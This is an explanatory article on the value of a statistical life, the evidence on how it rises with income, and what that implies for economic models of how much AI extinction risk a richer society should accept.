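# The rising value of statistical life and how much AI risk societies should accept

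## What the value of a statistical life measures

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Governments use it to judge whether a safety rule, such as one on car brakes or factory smoke, is worth its cost. The main official figures in the United States now exceed $10 million, and the value tends to be higher where people are richer.

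Economists have since applied the same idea to artificial intelligence. AI may raise incomes enormously, but many AI researchers warn that it may also carry an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. A society that accepts some of this risk for higher incomes resembles a worker who takes a hazardous job for better pay. How much risk it should accept depends partly on how fast the value of life rises as the society grows richer. If that value rises faster than consumption (the goods and services people use), a rich society gains little from more consumption and has much to lose, so it should accept less risk. Economists disagree about whether the value rises that fast, and many governments assume that it rises no faster than income.

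### A rate for small risks

Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and that each would pay $1,000 to remove it. On average, the hazard would kill one of them. Together they would pay 10,000 × $1,000, or $10 million, to prevent that one expected death. This amount is their value of a statistical life (VSL). The life is "statistical" because nobody knows beforehand who would die. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in that person's risk, $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, gives the same answer.

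*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a public explainer from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), derives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million from 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. The agency stresses that the total is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. It is also not a sum that anyone would accept in exchange for dying, since the money would be of little use to them. The VSL is a rate for small changes in risk and breaks down for large ones. A person who pays $1,000 to escape a 1 in 10,000 risk of death may well be unable to raise the $5 million that the same rate implies for a 1 in 2 risk.

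The term "value of a statistical life" causes enough confusion that EPA has tried to replace it. EPA staff compared it to a mugger's demand for "your money or your life", and proposed a "value of mortality risk" in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying. On that scale, a VSL of $10 million becomes $10. The proposal would have changed the units but not the underlying theory or data. In a white paper, EPA (2016) still planned to adopt a new term once it had updated its estimate, but its December 2024 guidelines kept the old one.

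The agency's rules typically change a person's yearly risk by 1 in 1,000 at most. Economic models of AI involve risks of several percent or more that everyone faces at once, so applying the VSL to extinction requires further argument.

### Evidence from wages and from surveys

Most estimates come from the labour market. Economists compare the pay of workers who are alike in skill, industry and region but whose jobs have different death rates. If a job with one extra death a year per 10,000 workers pays $1,000 a year more, those workers are trading money for risk at $10 million per expected death. The same reasoning applies to purchases of smoke detectors, bicycle helmets and safer cars.

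The main weakness of the wage method is that the risk is hard to measure. Researchers must know the danger each worker faces, assume that the worker knows it too, and separate its effect on pay from that of everything else that makes a job pleasant or unpleasant. EPA concedes in *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), an appendix to the guidelines, that its wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error. The appendix lists estimates of $5.60 million and $16.35 million from the same pair of researchers in the same year. Workplace risks also differ in kind from many of the risks that governments regulate. People choose their jobs more freely than the air they breathe, and a fall from a scaffold kills at once, whereas a carcinogen may take decades.

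Surveys avoid some of these problems. A researcher describes a small reduction in risk and asks what the respondent would pay for it, so surveys can cover any hazard and include people who earn no wage. But respondents don't actually pay, and many have trouble telling a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, although a consistent respondent would pay close to ten times as much to avoid the first.

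In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a US regulator, issued guidance that set the VSL of people under 18 at about $26 million, twice the adult figure, for use in sensitivity analyses. It withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and returned to a single VSL for all ages. The commission questioned whether survey answers could support the higher figure. The doubling rested on a handful of surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. Some of the differences between adults and children were not statistically significant, and none of the surveys concerned dangerous products. The commission also objected to a value that halves on a person's eighteenth birthday.

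*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) cites a 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that compared 277 studies from 49 countries. Hubbell and Krupnick argue that decades of scrutiny have kept the uncertainty within acceptable bounds for public policy. Even so, the 26 estimates behind the EPA's official figure range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. The 21 estimates from labour markets average about $11.7 million and the five from surveys average about $6.2 million, so the choice of method alone can nearly double the estimate.

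### Official values in the United States

The EPA's default VSL is $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. Analysts fitted a statistical distribution to 26 estimates and took the mean; the standard deviation is $7.2 million. The underlying studies appeared between 1974 and 1991, and EPA warns that they may reflect outdated preferences. According to *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, from the Washington research institution Resources for the Future, the agency has adjusted the number for inflation and income but has not incorporated new research since 1997. In its explainer, last updated in January 2026, EPA still gives the default as $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is the same estimate at older prices, and tells analysts to apply it regardless of the age or income of the people affected.

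The Department of Transportation uses a higher figure and raises it every year. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version effective from March 20, 2026, puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024 and $9.1 million for 2012. The method dates from 2013 and did not change in 2026. The whole increase since 2012 reflects higher prices and higher real incomes.

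The EPA did change how it uses its own number in 2026. In its economic analysis of a rule on gas-burning turbines, EPA (2026) announced in January that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it had enough confidence in the modelling. It would still count the emissions. The agency argued that its earlier point estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, especially where analysts multiplied each ton of pollution by a national average benefit. It listed the valuation of mortality among the uncertainties, along with the medical evidence and the assumptions about income growth.

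EPA's turbine analysis put the rule's net savings to industry at $33.8 million to $87.0 million between 2025 and 2032, at a 3 percent discount rate, but it reported the change in nitrogen oxides only in tons and put no dollar value on the health effects. Hubbell, who once led the EPA team that built its software for estimating health benefits, and Krupnick object that the costs are uncertain too, and that the agency gave that uncertainty a few lines and no numbers. An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that declining to monetize health effects does not mean ignoring them. That may be true of the agency's intentions, but a benefit without a dollar value cannot be included in a calculation of net benefits. Preventing deaths from fine particles and ozone had supplied most of the monetized benefits of federal regulation for decades, so the EPA still has a VSL but no longer applies it in the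 area where it mattered most.

### From a whole life to a year of life

To include the value of life in models of economic growth, economists express it relative to consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American who can expect to live another 40 years, which works out to $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth 6.25 times a year's consumption, which Jones rounds to 6. This ratio is the relative value of a life-year, written v(c), where c is consumption.

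For small risks, a ratio of 6 means that a person would give up about 6 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing that year of life.

Dividing by 40 assumes that every remaining year of life is equally valuable, however distant. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the same $10 million would imply about $433,000 per year of life and a ratio near 11. A ratio of 6 is therefore a round starting point, and a fairly low one for anyone who thinks that people discount their own future.

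The EPA does not recommend this kind of conversion for its own analyses because the evidence on age does not support it. If each year had a fixed value, the VSL would fall steadily as people aged. Many wage studies instead find that it rises until middle age and then declines, while other studies find no clear pattern or an increase with age. Two economists quoted in the Federal Register notice also recall the outcry when the EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in a 2003 analysis, after which agencies avoided the practice. Jones needs only a single average person, so the dispute over older people matters less for his purposes, but the size of the ratio still depends on how one spreads a VSL over the years.

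### The vocabulary of the models

Economists use utility to measure how good a person's life is over some period. In Jones's model, utility depends only on consumption, and being dead has a utility of zero. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. It falls as consumption rises, so another $1,000 adds more utility for someone who lives on $10,000 a year than for someone who lives on $100,000.

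Diminishing marginal utility explains why a year of life can be worth several times what a person consumes in it. The ratio of the year's value to consumption is v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c and u′(c) is the marginal utility at that level. The numerator includes all the utility of the year, including the large benefits of basic food and shelter. The denominator values every dollar of consumption at the marginal utility of the last dollar, which is lower than that of earlier dollars. If every dollar added as much utility as the first, and consumption were the only source of utility, the ratio would be 1.

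The curvature of utility, γ (gamma), describes how fast marginal utility, the utility of an extra unit of consumption, falls as consumption grows. In the standard utility function, doubling a person's consumption cuts marginal utility to a half when γ is 1, to a quarter when γ is 2 and to an eighth when γ is 3. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich the person is.

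Choices about AI have uncertain outcomes, so the models use expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that life today has a utility of 10 and that a new technology has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected utility of adopting it is 0.99 times the utility of the survivors. Adoption is therefore worthwhile only if the survivors' utility rises above about 10.1. The extra consumption needed to reach that level depends on γ.

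A social planner, an imagined single decision-maker, chooses whatever maximises the population's total expected welfare. This simplification leaves out politics, competition between firms and people's disagreements about risk.

The planner also has to compare the present with the future. The discount rate is the rate at which a model reduces the weight of future welfare. At 1 percent a year, a steady stream of utility that lasts forever is worth 100 times one year of it; at 2 percent it is worth 50 times. (The 3 percent in the turbine analysis applies to sums of money, which is a separate matter from how much the welfare of later people should count.)

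The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year means about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade and about a 63 percent chance within a century. A permanent hazard reduces the value of the future just as discounting does, because the planner expects fewer people to be alive to enjoy later years. With a discount rate of 1 percent and a hazard rate of 1 percent, the endless stream is again worth only 50 years of utility.

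## How much the value of life rises with income

The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by one percent. If the elasticity is exactly one, people give up the same share of their income for a given cut in risk however rich they become. If it is above one, the share grows as they get richer, and economists call safety a luxury good. If it is below one, the share shrinks, although the dollar amount still rises.

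If the elasticity is the same at every income, multiplying income by some factor multiplies the VSL by that factor raised to the power of the elasticity. Suppose real income and consumption per person in the United States both double while life expectancy stays the same. Jones starts with a VSL of $10 million and values a year of life at about 6 times a year's consumption.

| Income elasticity | VSL after income doubles | Value of a year of life, relative to a year's consumption |
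|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $14.1 million | 4.2 |
| 1 | $20 million | 6 |
| 1.6 | $30.3 million | 9.1 |

At the starting income, a person would give up about 6 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing that year. As income grows, that share rises to about 9 percent with an elasticity of 1.6 and falls to about 4 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. The gap widens with further growth, and after a tenfold rise in income, the ratio in the last column would be about 24 at the higher elasticity and 1.9 at the lower.

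An elasticity of 0.5 could not hold forever. In the standard model, a person's VSL is at least as large as the value of their remaining lifetime consumption, as Hammitt and Robinson (2011) explain in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, so the ratio of the two should not fall below 1. Starting from 6, the ratio would fall to 1 once income had risen 36-fold, which would take about 180 years at 2 percent annual growth but less than 40 years at 10 percent.

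### Pooling many studies

Wage studies rarely estimate the income elasticity of VSL directly. They use a job's danger to explain its pay, and because pay makes up most of a worker's income, it is hard to separate the effect of income from the pay being explained. Economists usually use meta-analysis instead, testing how VSL estimates from many studies vary with each sample's average income.

Viscusi and Aldy (2002), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries of the extra pay for jobs with a higher risk of death, and found an income elasticity of about 0.5 to 0.6. Four earlier meta-analyses had produced figures from 0.46 to 1.66. When Viscusi and Aldy applied versions of those models to their own set of studies, the range narrowed to between 0.51 and 0.61. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from the choice of studies. In the United States,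 according to Hammitt and Robinson, the EPA's central figure in 2011 was 0.4, based mainly on surveys, and the Department of Transportation used 0.55, based on Viscusi and Aldy.

Meta-analyses are biased if the published estimates are. Random error will produce some negative VSL estimates, which would mean that workers accept lower pay for more dangerous jobs. Researchers hesitate to report these estimates, or ones that look implausibly small, and journals hesitate to print them, so the published average is too high. This bias is detectable because the imprecise estimates that get published are mostly higher than the precise ones, instead of scattering evenly above and below them. Economists correct for it by adding each estimate's standard error, a measure of its imprecision, to the regression.

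Correcting for publication bias tends to lower the estimated elasticity. In *Publication selection and the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life*, Doucouliagos, Stanley and Viscusi (2014) analysed 101 estimates of the elasticity from 14 earlier meta-analyses. After correcting for this bias, they put the elasticity between about 0.25 and 0.63.

*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) uses 953 VSL estimates from 68 labour-market studies, 43 of them American. Its regressions compare estimates within the same article, which removes many differences in method between research teams. For the United States, correcting for publication bias lowered the income elasticity of VSL from 0.72 to 0.52. For the 13 other countries, the elasticity was about 1.1 with or without the correction, and not statistically different from one.

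The foreign studies in that sample also have problems. Their average VSL was $15.6 million, compared with $13.0 million in the American studies, even though their subjects had a lower average income (about $31,000, compared with about $45,000). Viscusi and Masterman attribute this to foreign researchers treating American values as the standard for a plausible result. Only two of the 13 countries, India and Pakistan, were not rich, so the contrast between 0.5 and 1.1 is an unreliable guide to how rich and poor countries differ.

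Viscusi and Masterman nevertheless suspect that the elasticity falls as people grow richer. They used quantile regression, which estimates the elasticity separately for low, middle and high VSLs instead of at the average, and found that it dropped from 2.58 among the lowest VSLs to 0.35 among the highest. But this method sorts the estimates by VSL, and a high VSL need not come from a rich sample. When they tested directly whether the elasticity varied with income, they found no significant effect.

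Surveys cover more poor countries than wage studies do. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used 1,145 survey estimates from 27 countries. They found an elasticity of 1.05 when they considered income alone, and about 0.7 when they controlled for the respondents' age and for the size and type of the risk. When they also corrected for publication bias, the elasticity was about 1.0 where the VSL was low and 0.55 where it exceeded $2 million, which their model associates with an annual income of only about $3,200. Without the controls, the elasticity for the higher VSLs was 0.85.

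The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a chapter of the 2025 review that Hubbell and Krupnick cite, contains the newest large set of estimates. Its regressions use 3,870 estimates, with data from 1970 to 2023. The elasticity is about 1.1 when GDP per person is the only explanatory variable and about 1.0 with controls for the method and date of the study. Results for rich countries alone vary widely, from −0.6 to 1.5, while those for low- and middle-income countries range from 1.16 to 2.14.

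These figures are higher than those of Doucouliagos and colleagues, but they still centre on the dividing line. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to use an elasticity of 1, both between countries and over time. Under that rule, real growth of 2 percent a year raises the VSL by 2 percent a year. For adjustments between countries, the OECD also recommends testing elasticities of 0.5 among rich countries and 1.5 among poorer ones.

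### Following one country over time

Meta-analyses mostly compare different people in different places, but Costa and Kahn (2004) followed a single country over time. In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980*, they estimated the VSL of American workers every ten years from 1940 to 1980 and compared it with gross national product per person. The VSL rose by 1.5 to 1.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in GNP per person.

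Taiwan's economy grew much faster. In *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022) estimated the VSL for every year from 1982 to 1997, using annual labour surveys of 10,457 to 13,161 workers and official death rates for 26 industries. The VSL rose from less than $1 million to about $6 million in 1991 dollars. Over the same years, GDP per person rose 2.7-fold and household labour income rose 1.6-fold, while the workplace death rate fell by almost half.

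The same rise appears in the wage premium for dangerous work. An extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death raised pay by roughly 1 to 7 percent, and the percentage tended to grow over the period. It would have stayed constant if the VSL had risen only as fast as wages.

"Survival is a Luxury Good", a 2000 draft by the same three economists, reported elasticities of 2 to 3 with respect to national product per person. The final version rephrased the title as a question, and its preferred estimates were lower, between 0.65 and 0.91.

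The reversal results from how workers choose jobs. In any one year, more dangerous jobs pay more. Each worker picks a job, and the extra pay for one slightly more dangerous than that reveals the worker's VSL. As Taiwan grew, wages rose, the extra pay for a given increase in danger went up, and workers ended up in safer jobs. A change in the average VSL therefore reflects changes in the jobs on offer and in who takes them, as well as higher incomes.

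Hammitt and colleagues found a sign of this mixing in their data. In the simple comparison over time, the VSL was lower when average risk was higher. Standard theory predicts the opposite for an individual, since someone who already faces more danger has less reason to hold on to money. The likely explanation is that people who mind danger less take the more dangerous jobs.

Their correction has two stages:

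- First, they predicted how risky a job each worker would take from characteristics such as age, education and household income, and calculated the worker's VSL at that job from the wage equation for the year.
- Then they pooled all workers and years and estimated how the predicted VSL varied with household income, holding predicted risk and several personal characteristics constant.

Holding average risk constant lowered the elasticity with respect to household income from 4.0–4.8 to 2.0–3.7, and the elasticity with respect to GDP per person from 2.4–3.0 to 1.3–1.7. Most of the lower figures were not significantly different from one. All the two-stage estimates were significantly below one.

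A drawback of the correction is that it pools workers, so it relies on differences between richer and poorer households in the same year as well as on growth over time. The wage equation sets a single percentage premium for danger in each year, so the predicted VSLs of two workers in the same year differ only as much as their predicted pay does. Part of the corrected elasticity therefore reflects how closely a worker's pay tracks household income, which has little to do with growth. The method also assumes that workers' preferences stayed the same for 16 years.

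Hammitt and colleagues argue that the job-choice problem also undermines Costa and Kahn's result. It does not affect surveys, in which the researcher sets the risk. The only survey evidence over time that they cite comes from the Chinese city of Chengdu, where similar surveys in 2005 and 2016 imply an elasticity of 3.0. But with only two dates, this estimate cannot separate the effect of income from the effects of anything else that changed in Chengdu over those 11 years.

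The OECD data allow a broader test. When the regression uses only changes within countries, the elasticity is 1.4 or 1.6 (the chapter gives both figures), higher than in the comparison between countries. But the confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to 4.8, so it rules out almost no values of interest. Only about 40 percent of the estimates contribute to this test, and most of those come from a few repeatedly studied countries.

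### Comparing people within one country

Researchers can also use surveys to compare richer and poorer respondents at a single point in time. In the United States and other rich countries, these comparisons usually give low elasticities, often between 0.1 and 0.4. Of two studies in China, one found an elasticity of about 0.06 to 0.2 and the other about 1.4. Hammitt and Robinson could not identify the reason for the gap.

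Wage data on individual Americans give a much higher elasticity. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2010), whose work Hammitt and Robinson describe, combined a long-running survey of the same households with a complete census of deaths at work. They used quantile regression to estimate the wage premium for danger at several points of the wage distribution. The elasticity was 2.24 at the tenth percentile and 1.23 at the ninetieth, and averaged 1.44.

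Hammitt and Robinson suggest that this decline could reconcile the evidence. Elasticities would be low in rich populations and high in poorer ones, including rich countries at an earlier stage of their growth. The idea is plausible but resolves only part of the conflict. A worker at the tenth percentile of that sample earned about $20,300 a year in 2007 dollars, far above the average income in a poor country. Even the best-paid workers had an elasticity above one, more than twice the 0.52 that Viscusi and Masterman obtained by pooling American wage studies. Income differences cannot explain that gap, since both estimates are for the United States.

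### What changes along with income

Other things change as a country grows richer, and a researcher comparing wages over time will attribute their effects to income unless they can be separated. In Taiwan the average worker in the sample was almost five years older in 1997 than in 1982 and had two more years of schooling. New industries such as microelectronics were safer than steelmaking and offered better careers. Steelmakers may have had to raise wages to keep their workers, and some of that extra pay would look like compensation for danger. Hammitt and colleagues note that these changes would make the estimated elasticity too high.

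They also describe an error in the other direction. Workers in a country that has only begun to industrialise may regard danger as a fixed part of factory life, and so spend their rising incomes on consumer goods even if they would have paid for safety had they thought it was available.

Attitudes to risk may also change, though it is unclear in which direction. A society used to safety might demand even more of it, which would raise the VSL by more than income growth alone would. But in the OECD's regressions on studies from 2009 onwards, more recent estimates were lower after controlling for GDP per person and valuation method.

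Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness, because rich and poor countries also differ in health care, job markets and culture. Controls can remove some of these differences, but the estimate depends on which controls are used. In Masterman and Viscusi's survey data, it fell from 1.05 to about 0.7 with different controls. Even if people in richer countries have higher VSLs on average, a person's VSL would not necessarily rise by the same proportion if that person became richer.

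### Carrying values to poor countries

Hammitt and Robinson have a different objection to low elasticities, which is that they produce implausibly high values for poor countries. In 2007 average income was about $46,000 in the United States and $1,900 in sub-Saharan Africa. With a VSL of $6.3 million, the average American would pay $630 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, or 1.4 percent of a year's income. An elasticity of 0.5 implies that the average African would pay $130 for the same reduction, or 7 percent of a year's income.

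People that poor spend most of their money on staying alive. For less than $130, many of them could buy better food or basic medicine that would reduce their risk more, and a few purchases at $130 would use up their budgets. With an elasticity of 1, the payment stays at 1.4 percent of income. With an elasticity of 1.5, it falls to 0.3 percent, and Hammitt and Robinson find the lower figure more believable for people this poor.

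High elasticities can also give poor countries a lower VSL than theory allows. For Liberia, where income per person was $290, an elasticity of 1.5 gives a VSL of $3,200. In theory, the VSL should be at least as large as the amount a person can expect to consume over the rest of life, but $3,200 is less than half of that amount for the average Liberian, which is $6,535 at a 3 percent discount rate. Hammitt and Robinson advise analysts to test a range of elasticities and to use future income or consumption as a lower bound.

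Masterman and Viscusi reply that nobody knows what share of income a very poor person ought to pay for safety, so economists should measure that share instead of ruling some answers out. Their own estimates imply that people in the poorest countries would give up 2.3 or 6.2 percent of income, depending on the controls, to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, compared with 1.7 percent in the United States. However, Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, point out that economists know less about how much poorer populations value reducing these risks than about how much people in rich countries do.

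The objection makes it hard to believe that an elasticity of 0.5 holds all the way from extreme poverty to American incomes. But it does not show what the elasticity is above American incomes, which is the range that matters for AI. The United States was far poorer in 1940 than it is now, so an elasticity of 1.6 in the mid-twentieth century could be compatible with one near 0.5 today.

### Which evidence fits a society growing richer

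AI raises the question of how one society's valuation of life changes as its income grows, and studies over time come closest to that question in design. Jones (2011) relied on them for that reason in *Life and Growth*, an earlier paper on growth and dangerous technology. Jones called direct evidence "surprisingly difficult to come by" and acknowledged that Viscusi and Aldy's elasticity was below one. But Costa and Kahn's study and the 2000 draft on Taiwan suggested that the value of life rises roughly twice as fast as income, which Jones took as support for a curvature of utility, γ, above 1.3.

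That support is weaker now. Hammitt and colleagues have abandoned the high Taiwanese figure, and their criticism also applies to Costa and Kahn's estimate. It doesn't apply to the Chengdu surveys, but those cover only two dates, and the OECD's within-country estimate is too imprecise to settle the question.

For projections within one country, Masterman and Viscusi recommend their estimates with controls, because they assume that factors other than income stay fixed. These estimates give an elasticity of about 0.55 for a rich country. The assumption is reasonable over a few years but doubtful over several decades, as populations age, industries change and people come to expect more safety.

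Researchers disagree partly about what should count as an effect of growth. If prosperity makes people less tolerant of danger or gives them more ways to buy safety, a forecast of what a richer society will pay should include those changes, and a simple comparison over time captures them. Jones's model holds preferences fixed and requires the effect of higher consumption alone, so estimates that isolate income suit it better. For rich countries, most of those estimates are below one, with Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak's figures the main exception.

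All of these studies use data on incomes that people have already reached. The OECD warns that extrapolating between countries is especially uncertain at very low and very high GDP per person, and an economy that AI had made ten times richer would be far richer than any in the OECD's data.

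## When the value of life rises faster than consumption

Economic models of AI risk start from a utility function, whose curvature determines how fast the value of life rises, rather than using measured income elasticities directly. The curvature can also be inferred from those elasticities, which reflect people's choices about safety. For rich countries, the inferred curvature is usually lower than the level at which the models favour caution.

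### The utility function and its ceiling

Jones uses a function that is standard in economic work on saving and risk. A person who consumes c in a year has a utility of

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where γ is the curvature of utility and ū ("u-bar") is a constant. When γ is exactly 1, the fraction would mean dividing by zero, and the function becomes ū + log c, using the natural logarithm.

Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero by convention, so life must have positive utility or the people in the model would prefer to die. When γ is above 1, the second term of the utility function is negative (with γ = 2, it equals −1/c), so the constant ū must be large enough to keep total utility positive.

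We can infer ū from choices that affect the risk of death, but not from how people save or gamble with money, because adding the same constant to every year of life doesn't change how they save or gamble. Jones therefore picks the ū that makes a year of life worth 6 times a year's consumption in the United States today. If today's average consumption is set to 1, ū is 6 for logarithmic utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

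When γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on utility. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so as consumption grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero and utility approaches 7 but never reaches it. The average American already has a utility of 6, so even infinite consumption would raise it by only about 17 percent. With γ = 3, the increase would be about 8 percent. With γ at or below 1, utility has no upper limit.

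In *Life and Growth*, Jones uses sushi to explain the ceiling. Someone who already eats it for lunch, for dinner and as a midnight snack gains little from also having it for breakfast, but an extra day of life adds a whole day of good meals.

### From curvature to elasticity

In this function marginal utility, u′(c), is c^(−γ), so the relative value of a life-year is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ),

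or simply ū + log c when γ is 1.

When γ is above 1, v(c) grows without limit as consumption rises, roughly in proportion to consumption when γ is 2 and to its square when γ is 3. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), it also grows without limit, but very slowly. Raising v from 6 to 10 then takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, compared with a 57 percent increase when γ is 2. When γ is below 1, v(c) approaches 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5.

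A short calculation connects this to the data. When consumption rises by 1 percent, utility rises by 1/v percent and marginal utility falls by γ percent. The value of a life-year is the first divided by the second, so it rises by the sum of the two:

elasticity of the value of a life-year with respect to consumption = γ + 1/v(c).

This rule and the figures in the following table follow from the formula for v(c), starting from a v of 6. Jones does not state the rule or calculate the figures.

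| γ | Elasticity today | v after consumption doubles | v after consumption rises tenfold | Highest possible utility (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 2.9 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 1.0 | 6 | 6 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 1.17 | 6.7 | 8.3 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 2.17 | 13 | 69 | 117 |
| 3 | 3.17 | 25.5 | 650 | 108 |

An elasticity of 0.6, which is typical of estimates for rich countries, implies a γ of about 0.43. The elasticity of 1 that the OECD recommends implies a γ of 0.83. A γ of 2 requires an elasticity of almost 2.2, which is higher than nearly all estimates for rich countries. With a γ of 2, people with ten times today's consumption would give up almost 7 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing that year.

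The table also shows that the value of life rises faster than consumption whenever the elasticity is above 1, but utility has a ceiling only if γ is above 1, which today requires an elasticity above about 1.17. With an elasticity of 1.1, safety would be a luxury good, but utility would have no ceiling.

These conversions assume that consumption rises in proportion to income, and the VSL in proportion to the value of a life-year. If people save more as they grow richer, so that consumption rises by only 0.8 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, an income elasticity of 0.6 becomes a consumption elasticity of 0.75, and γ is 0.58. The starting ratio matters less. With a v of 11, which a 3 percent discount rate gives, an elasticity of 0.6 implies a γ of 0.51. Neither change brings γ close to 1.

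The elasticity also changes as consumption grows, approaching 1 if γ is below 1 and γ itself if γ is 1 or more. An elasticity of 0.6 is therefore temporary in this function, and a society that became rich enough would value life in proportion to its consumption.

### Kaplow's puzzle

The same γ describes how people feel about gambles with money, and economists usually call it the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If a coin toss would permanently either double or halve a person's consumption, someone with γ = 2 would give up 20 percent of consumption to avoid it. Someone with γ = 1 would be indifferent. Someone with γ = 0.43 would want about 14 percent more consumption in return for passing it up, which seems far too reckless to describe most people.

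Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk*, set out this conflict. Financial economists had estimated coefficients of risk aversion (γ) above one, and often much higher. Under the rule above, the income elasticity of the VSL always exceeds γ by 1/v, so it should also be above one. But studies of labour and product markets had put it at 0.5 to 0.6.

Either people are less averse to risk than financial economists believed, the VSL rises faster with income than most studies find, or the model that links the two is wrong.

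### How curved utility is

Estimates of γ vary widely with the method. *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty, 2003) reports values above 10 from studies of investors' portfolios and of the extra return on shares, 2 to 10 from studies of insurance, and 0 to 15 from experiments. Most economists relied on introspection and settled on a value between 1 and 5.

Some of the high figures result from publication bias. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how consumption moves with the returns on assets. The raw estimates average 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance, but correcting for the bias lowers the averages to 1 in economics and to between 2 and 7 in finance. They also collected the values that researchers assume in their models, and the most common was 10, compared with 1 among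 the estimates. These findings weaken one of Jones's reasons for concentrating on γ above 1, which is that a large economics literature does the same.

Working hours offer a different kind of evidence about γ. Suppose someone lives entirely on wages and their hourly wage rises by 1 percent. An hour of work now buys 1 percent more, but the worker is richer, so each extra unit of consumption is worth γ percent less to them. The benefit of working an extra hour therefore changes by 1 − γ percent. If γ were 3, a pay rise would make work much less attractive and people would cut their hours sharply, which they do not do.

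Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, applied this reasoning to 33 sets of estimates and found an average γ of 0.71, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. The main complication is that people may value consumption more when they work more, which would keep them working after a pay rise even if γ were high. Chetty estimated how large this effect could be from people who lose their jobs, whose consumption falls by less than 10 percent. Allowing for the largest effect consistent with that evidence raised the average γ only to 0.97. For γ to exceed 2, pay rises would have to reduce work by more than they did in any of the 33 sets of estimates.

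Other economists have cited this result for more than it supports. In *Life and Growth*, Jones lists Chetty's paper among the evidence that γ is above 1. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2011), in *Policy Relevant Heterogeneity in the Value of Statistical Life*, cite it as evidence for a γ of around 2. But 2 is Chetty's upper limit, and both averages are below 1.

Saving decisions point to a higher figure. In the standard model, people's willingness to move consumption between years in response to interest rates equals 1/γ. Elminejad and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that put this willingness at about a third, which implies a γ of 3. But Jones acknowledges two studies, one by Vissing-Jorgensen and Attanasio and one by Gruber, that found a willingness above 1, which suggests a γ below 1.

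If attitudes to risk imply a γ of 1 and saving implies 3, no single γ describes both. This is why Elminejad and colleagues do not recommend logarithmic utility, even though their corrected estimate of risk aversion in economics is 1. It is unclear which figure applies to AI risk. Accepting a chance of extinction in return for higher consumption is a gamble, but it also trades consumption against years of life, and neither labour markets nor asset markets offer that choice directly.

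Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, is sceptical of all the methods for estimating how marginal utility changes with income, because each needs strong assumptions that researchers do not always recognise. He asks how to weigh benefits to rich people against benefits to poor people, and concludes that analysts have to choose the weights by judgement.

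### Whether the VSL rises faster than most studies find

Kniesner and colleagues offer their own wage study as the solution to Kaplow's puzzle. Its average elasticity of 1.44 is high enough to be consistent with a γ above 1. They argue that meta-analyses understate the elasticity because each study contributes a single average VSL, which hides the differences between that study's low-paid and high-paid workers.

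Their result depends on a modest difference in the percentage wage premium that workers receive for dangerous work. The VSL at the ninetieth percentile of wages was about five times the VSL at the tenth, mostly because the same percentage premium is worth more dollars on a higher wage. The percentage premium was only about 1.5 times as large for the better-paid workers, but this difference pushes the elasticity above one.

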